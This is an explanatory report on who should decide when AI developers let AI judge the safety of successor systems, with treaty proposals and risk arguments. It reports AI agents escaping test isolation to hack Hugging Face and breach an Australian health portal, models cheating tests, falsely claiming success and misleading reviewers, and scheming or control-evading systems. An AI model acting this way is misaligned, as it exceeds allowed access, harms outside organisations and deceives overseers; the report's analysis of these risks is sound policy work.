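# International oversight and red lines on automating alignment and AI research

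## Automated AI research, the alignment handoff, and who decides today

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now give much of this work to their own models and intend to give them more. Some of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to check that they do. If a developer wrongly trusts its AI's judgment on whether the next AI is safe, the harm may reach people in countries that had no part in the decision. No international body has a say in that decision today, and people disagree about whether one should and what powers it would need.

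Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. It is fully autonomous when humans no longer direct it. Companies use the phrase somewhat loosely. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and says its Claude models cannot yet do this. OpenAI has a team called Recursive Self-Improvement. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* says the team's purpose is to build systems that speed up research at the company and eventually conduct it, which includes much work that people still direct. Recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

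A handoff is a decision to let AI systems judge whether later systems are safe when humans can no longer check that judgment independently. A developer makes a handoff when its staff act on a model's safety verdict despite being unable to tell whether it is correct. Asking a model to write a safety test is not a handoff if staff then rerun the test and read the results.

### From reviewed code to unchecked judgment

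It helps to think of reliance on AI as a ladder:

1. AI writes code that humans review.
2. AI runs experiments that humans choose.
3. AI chooses the experiments.
4. AI judges whether its successor is safe, and humans cannot check.

Anthropic has examples of all but the last. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. In one experiment with a fixed goal, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

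The example of AI choosing the experiments comes from alignment research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

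Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on research decisions that have no rubric. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

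No developer claims to have reached the top of the ladder. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The top differs in kind from the levels below it. Even a high percentage of automated work does not show that a handoff has happened, because a developer could automate nearly all of its research and still have people decide whether its systems are safe. It could also hand that decision to AI while people still wrote half the code.

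The handoff might also happen without a formal decision. Anthropic's monitoring suggests how. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. One automated monitor passes or blocks their actions before execution. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a human. Staff can presumably open any transcript, so this is not a handoff. But humans already do little of the checking, and their share could shrink further through small steps that each look reasonable.

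### What the developers report about themselves

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers production code that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, put the share at 90% or more.

In September Anthropic added a broader measure, which it calls a prototype. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the "leads" level, a human writes a high-level prompt and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Mint reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large portions of a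 task under close human direction. None of the work had reached AL5.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the same post reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

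These figures are all self-reported, and they measure different things. Anthropic counts lines of code for one figure and, for the other, tasks it reconstructs from Slack messages and other internal records. OpenAI counts time, reporting that its research organisation runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) turned that into more than three days of "research output" per human day, which is a much bigger claim than OpenAI's because an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

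The volume of code is misleading in a similar way. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that the increase still implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish also rely on AI judgments, so part of the evidence on how far to trust AI assumes that those judgments are reliable. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to grade its agents.

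The nearest thing to an outside check came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research at the company's invitation. METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate is fragile, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It is also hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

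METR's findings place Anthropic roughly where it places itself on the ladder. Humans remain in control of the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise took the assessment to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

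### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

Developers expect to have too few people to check the work of automated AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems do AI research at expert level for about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so people inside frontier companies share the concern. Safety teams of today's size could not read everything such a workforce produced, let alone test it.

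They would also have less time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when a better model does more of the work on the next one, the next one arrives sooner, so each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build its successor. Anthropic already has a mild form of this problem, since human code review has become a bottleneck there.

If safety checks have to keep up with automated AI research, the obvious step is to automate them too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki writes in an essay that OpenAI does not put extra effort into making its models better at mathematics because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Kahn reports that Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems.

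The experiment with the weak supervisor is decent evidence that this could work for some problems. The agents were fast and cheap (about $22 an hour), and they beat the humans by a wide margin. But they had a score to improve. A handoff would require knowing whether a new model will behave well in situations its developers never tried, and nobody has a comparable score for that.

The plan also needs some trustworthy AI to start from. Chan and colleagues regard the reliable use of AI for oversight as an unsolved problem, and add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to notice when it goes wrong. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. The extra labour from AI does not necessarily go to alignment, either. Mint reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety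 work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work.

### Who decides today

Today the developer of an AI system decides whether to pause its development. OpenAI writes that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and those people work at OpenAI. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls. OpenAI presents the pause as an application of its own commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough.

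Such commitments appear in the companies' safety frameworks (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework). The companies adopted the commitments voluntarily and also interpret them. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic declared in a share-offering document on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expects from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

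Public authorities have a smaller role. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice, which all address frontier developers. But Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting duties either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, President Trump has rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

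There is no approval process above the national level. Anthropic says that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Pachocki wants the voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. OpenAI itself says that whether and how to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", but it has not said which electorate it has in mind.

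There are five main answers to whether someone else should decide, and who. States could sign a treaty that bans the most dangerous forms of automated AI research until developers show that the research is safe. They could agree on red lines, meaning limits on AI development or behaviour that nobody may cross or that trigger an agreed response when crossed. Developers could go ahead under shared safety standards, with an agreed way to slow down together if the evidence suggests that continuing is unsafe. Governments could pool the work in one multinational project and decide on a handoff together. Or the decision could stay with the companies and the national governments that have authority over them.

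## Why one actor's reliance on AI judgment is said to endanger everyone

The case for giving outsiders a role in a handoff rests on four claims:

1. An AI system's judgment about whether another AI is aligned can be wrong without anyone noticing.
2. The error can pass to later systems.
3. The resulting harm would not stop at a national border.
4. The people exposed to the harm had no say in the decision.

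If all four hold, a handoff has an externality, meaning it harms or benefits people who took no part in the decision. Few would dispute that outsiders have no say today, but the claim that a mistaken safety verdict could lead to a worldwide catastrophe is much more contested.

### Whether anyone would notice a wrong verdict

The most detailed argument that people could miss the error is in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It starts from a plan like the one developers seem to have in mind, in which one generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys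 the new generation, which then helps assess its own successor.

A scheming AI could sabotage this plan, but Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not scheming. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would at least know it had failed. They worry that the plan could appear to work, with convincing research and a favourable assessment, even though the model is misaligned.

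This could happen because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is interpreting test results. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how well a good score predicts behaviour elsewhere.

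Errors can also arise in adding up the evidence. Suppose AI agents write ten papers, and each supports the conclusion that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they make a strong case. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, it undermines all of them. The overall assessment can then be badly overconfident even if each paper is sound on its own terms.

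Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is a test. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they probably share blind spots. Finally, agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

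In most sciences, researchers eventually discover their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake did little damage in the meantime. An AI developer might discover an alignment mistake only after deploying the misaligned system.

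This is an argument about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. There is some evidence that current models do unreliable work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in today's models is often easy to spot, partly because their intentions tend to appear in their written reasoning.

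The best evidence on the other side is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In it, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each tried to fix a known failure in a small AI model. The ten failures included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to two days. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

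Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average and cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat.

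A smaller experiment in the same study used one model to align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

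These results are strong evidence against the view that AI cannot do useful alignment research. They are only weak evidence against Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which concerns problems that nobody has a good test for. In this study, people had already named each failure and chosen the tests for it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and they expect some dangerous failures to have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models.

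The study's figures on cheating have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of those eight ranked near the top. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that this model can detect. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of shared blind spot.

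### How an error could reach later systems

If a misaligned model passes assessment by mistake, it is then used to help assess its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of the next ones. Errors can also spread without any bad intent. If AI agents invent a flawed measure of alignment, all later research that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw.

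Repeating safety assessments raises the chance that at least one will clear a misaligned model. For example, if each assessment has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations of models is about 18%. In an intelligence explosion, those ten generations might not take very long.

This calculation leaves out ways the chain could break. A later, better team might catch what an earlier one missed. The developer could also run a separate check with an older model that it has good reason to trust. A poorly supported verdict can also be right by luck. How far an error spreads depends on how much independent checking remains.

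Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that much checking would remain. He thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would be humans' last piece of alignment work. People might keep a formal power to object, but he expects them to have trouble using it. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to the label, people would find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead, he would still rather have some automated alignment process than none.

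### Harm beyond the developer's country

Two incidents in 2026 show that a failure inside one company can reach outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

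In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. It was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no private data about individuals, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Australia's systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

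The two incidents show that a model under test at an American company can end up in another organisation's computers, or another country's, without anyone at the company intending it, and that the affected country may not find out for months. Both began in internal tests, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied. Neither incident was a handoff, because OpenAI was testing its models and nobody had relied on one AI's judgment that another was safe. The known damage in Australia was also minor.

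*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the steps that would lead to a worldwide catastrophe: a dangerous process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, efforts to stop them fail, and efforts to recover fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that AI agents can cause unintended effects outside the company that runs them, but not that people would be unable to stop a larger failure.

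Still, a failure could spread much further. If hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries depend on one model, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable systems could keep running outside their developer's control, in networks that are hard to contain and act against human interests. At the extreme, they think this could lead to human extinction. They stress that such effects are uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond, and it might also speed up safety research.

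Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about what it would look like. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, while others pictured AI that acts directly in the physical world or whose thinking humans could not follow at all. He also points out that Anthropic, in its own post on the subject, expects no immediate change in how industry and society work.

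Much of the disagreement over international oversight may result from these different expectations about AI. People who expect stronger software see a cybersecurity problem that national authorities can probably handle, while people who expect AI beyond human understanding see a decision that no single country should make.

### What the developer stands to lose

The Australian government had no say in whether OpenAI ran its test. It can act only afterwards, and it has set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. Acting afterwards is a reasonable remedy for a breached portal, but not for a disaster from which nobody recovers.

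People everywhere are affected by foreign decisions they had no vote on, and most of those decisions do not call for an international body. Having no vote matters more when the decision-maker has much weaker reasons to be careful than everyone else combined. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a handoff brings the world 100 units of benefit, of which the developer captures 10. If it fails, the world loses 10,000 units, of which the developer bears 10. At a 2% chance of failure, the developer goes ahead because its expected loss is 0.2 units against a gain of 10. But the handoff should not happen, because the world's expected loss is 200 units against a gain of 100.

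Now suppose the chance of failure is 0.5%. The developer still goes ahead, but this time the world should want it to, because the expected loss is only 50. A veto would make the world worse off, so an externality alone does not justify one. The externality does mean that outsiders can learn very little from the developer's willingness to proceed, since this developer would accept almost any chance of failure, while the world should accept at most 1%.

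The developer's staff would die in a catastrophe too, so a loss of 10 units is far too low for the worst cases. The developer's incentives depend on how its share of the loss compares with its share of the gain. If it captures a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the loss, it also stops at a 1% risk, and its interests match the world's. If it bears a fifth of the loss, it stops at 0.5% and turns down some handoffs that would be good for everyone else.

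But people who care about their own survival may not give full weight to eight billion other lives. They may also think holding back would do little to protect them if they expect a rival to go ahead. Many failures would not kill the developer's staff and would mainly harm outsiders, as the Medicare breach did. Some insiders are not reassured by sharing the risk. Conitzer recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he believed both companies were "gambling with our lives".

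The benefits of a handoff and the harms of delaying one are also externalities. In the example, 90 of the 100 units of benefit go to people other than the developer. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. With a delay, some patients would then die before a cure arrived, and they have no say in whether the developer refuses a handoff or goes ahead with one.

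Whether a delay is worth it depends on what people do with the time. Suppose, in the same example, that waiting a year sets the world back 5 units and that safety research during the year cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%. The expected result improves from a loss of 100 units to a gain of 45. If safety doesn't improve during the year, the world loses another 5 units. The power to impose delays is also a risk, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use it to slow down every company except a favoured one.

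The example's conclusion also depends heavily on how bad a failure would be. If the worst case is a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10,000, the world should accept up to a 10% chance of failure, and the handoff with a 2% chance becomes a good idea. Nobody has reliable figures for either the size of the loss or its probability. The externality argument gives people outside the company a reason to want a say in the decision, but it doesn't determine what they should decide.

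### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all developers cared only about the good of humanity, they would still tend to take too many risks, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone.

They give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. In a real case from 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner did, thinking that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

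In their model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so no individual is biased. But the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, and the overestimate tends to grow with the size of the group. If each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

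Suppose five developers are each considering an unsafe handoff, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If at least three of the five must judge it safe before any can go ahead, the chance falls to about 0.9%.

Caution has a mirror cost. Suppose now that the handoff is safe, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be unsafe. The choice of rule then works in the opposite direction:

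| Rule | Chance that an unsafe handoff goes ahead | Chance that a safe handoff is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every actor a veto prevents one actor's error from causing a harmful action, but it also lets one actor's error block a beneficial one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. Majority voting handles both problems well, at least when the actors' errors are independent.

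Developers' errors probably would not be independent. They read the same research, use similar tests and might ask similarly trained AI systems for advice. Suppose that a shared flaw in the evidence misleads all five developers at once in 5% of cases, that their other errors are independent, and that each developer's total error rate is still 10%. The chance that at least one proceeds with an unsafe handoff is then about 27%, and a majority vote cuts it only to about 5%. If all their errors are shared, for example because they all trust the same faulty test, voting doesn't help and the chance is 10% either way.

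History also gives some reason to be wary of suppressing independent action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that a rule against acting alone might not have made the past better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, gives this point much more weight. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. Most of those rebels also could not have done irreversible damage to the whole world, so their record is a weak guide to a handoff, and earlier disputes over particle colliders are a closer comparison.

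Actors can reduce the unilateralist's curse without an international body. They can share their evidence, or each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, if two actors could take the step, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds about half the typical error in such estimates. With four actors, the estimate should exceed the full typical error. Actors can also agree to follow a group decision even when they privately disagree with it.

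Deferring to national law helps less than it might seem to. If each developer obeys its own government, the competition shifts from developers to governments, and the country that is most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it.

The remaining problem is who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a practical advantage in limiting the vote to those who could carry out the project, since they are relatively easy to identify. But this excludes anyone who could have developed the ability and chose not to because it seemed too dangerous, which biases the vote towards going ahead. It also excludes everyone who would be affected but couldn't carry out the project themselves, so a vote among frontier developers might prevent some reckless handoffs but would still give the Australian government no say.

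## The case for a treaty ban until safety is shown

Supporters of a treaty ban want governments to halt AI development before AI systems can automate AI research, and to lift the halt only when people know how to make far more capable systems safe. They think it is too early to discuss who should vote on a handoff, because they would not let any state or company reach that point.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the most detailed proposal for a treaty ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI),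 which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### The argument for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods, everyone will die, but a much weaker claim is enough to justify the treaty. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept, and point out that nuclear regulators act on far smaller risks. The 10% comes from surveys and personal estimates, so it is better evidence of how worried experts are than of how large the danger is.

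Scher and colleagues' doubts about alignment start with how developers make AI. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numerical values that determine a model's behaviour, and no one can read a model's goals from those values or edit them by hand. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humans could not recover from a failure.

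The halt has to be worldwide because others would overtake anyone who stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

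Miotti (2023) had drafted a treaty himself three years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed to ban AI systems developed with more than a set amount of computation, and to regulate those above a lower limit. An international agency, which states would negotiate later, could lift the ban if there was compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and ASI safely. The draft put no limits on research. It provided for lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

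### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article I forbids states from developing ASI or permitting anything that would "materially advance" towards it. The other articles turn this into rules that inspectors could check. The main rules limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Computation used in training | What the draft requires |
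|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report in advance, approved techniques only, and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | A ban |

The upper limit is the same as Miotti's, and it is low compared with the computing power used to train existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, estimates that about 30 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

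States would also have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily complete a banned run. People might evade this limit by spreading a run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this problem.

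Limits on computation alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run that nobody has to report could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. A later MIRI analysis suggests that the factor might be as high as 60 for matching abilities that existing models already have, in which case this would take little more than a year.

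The draft therefore restricts research as well. Article VIII covers four kinds:

- major improvements in training general-purpose AI
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into "Controlled" and "Banned". States would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. The division could revise these categories as the field changed.

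The United States and China could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. The auditors would look for forbidden research but would not judge whether a system was safe, because nobody would be making that decision yet under the ban.

An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, oversees the agency. It decides by consensus, and either country can veto the agency's decisions. The veto matters most for ending the ban. The treaty's 15 articles contain no test of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions elsewhere, including an alignment field with years of successes, agreement among experts that its methods work on ASI, and strong controls on misuse. But lifting the ban would take an amendment that both countries accept, so either could keep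 it in place after it had stopped being useful. Australia would gain protection from an American company's handoff but would have no vote on when handoffs could begin.

### How the two drafts differ

| | MIRI draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency |
| Council | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 states, mostly by majority vote |
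| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written US and Chinese approval | May go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days |
| Research on better training methods | Restricts large improvements | Restricts any improvement |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricts research that would materially advance towards ASI | Restricts all research |
| Auditors | From the United States and China | From the agency |
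| Money for alignment research | No matching clause | Voluntary contributions from states |

The book's draft gives the rest of the world more say than the MIRI draft does. Its council has ten elected members plus the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and every member state votes in a conference that sets overall policy. But a majority could order an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection. It is easier to imagine two rivals signing the MIRI draft, because neither could be outvoted.

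### AI systems that do AI research

The MIRI draft's articles don't mention AI systems doing AI research, but the surrounding text does. Scher and colleagues write that they aim to halt progress "before the creation of AGI systems that could automate AI research", where AGI means AI at human level in all cognitive domains. They warn that if developers have already trained "AI that can substantially automate AI development itself", governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In their notes on monitoring chips, they say it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing "research that advances the creation of superintelligence" than to verify that nobody is training a new one. They also suggest that inspectors could examine training data to check that new models "aren't being trained for specifically dangerous tasks (like automating AI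 research)".

The articles still apply to automated research by implication. Article VIII defines restricted research by what it would achieve, regardless of who or what does the work. States must also prevent banned research by "any entity" in their jurisdiction.

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to find a cheaper way to train language models. The agent runs on an existing model in a monitored data centre. It tests its ideas in 50 small training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP each, on 16 H100s that the laboratory owns. Together the runs use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and take about four days.

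The rule on chip clusters doesn't apply, because it covers only clusters larger than 16 H100s. The training limits don't apply either, because even combined, the runs total less than 10²² FLOP. If the agent made 200 runs, the total would be 2 × 10²² FLOP and the laboratory might have to report it, because the draft counts a "large-scale" search through training settings as a training run. The laboratory could then use only techniques on the agency's approved list, which would not include one the agent had just invented.

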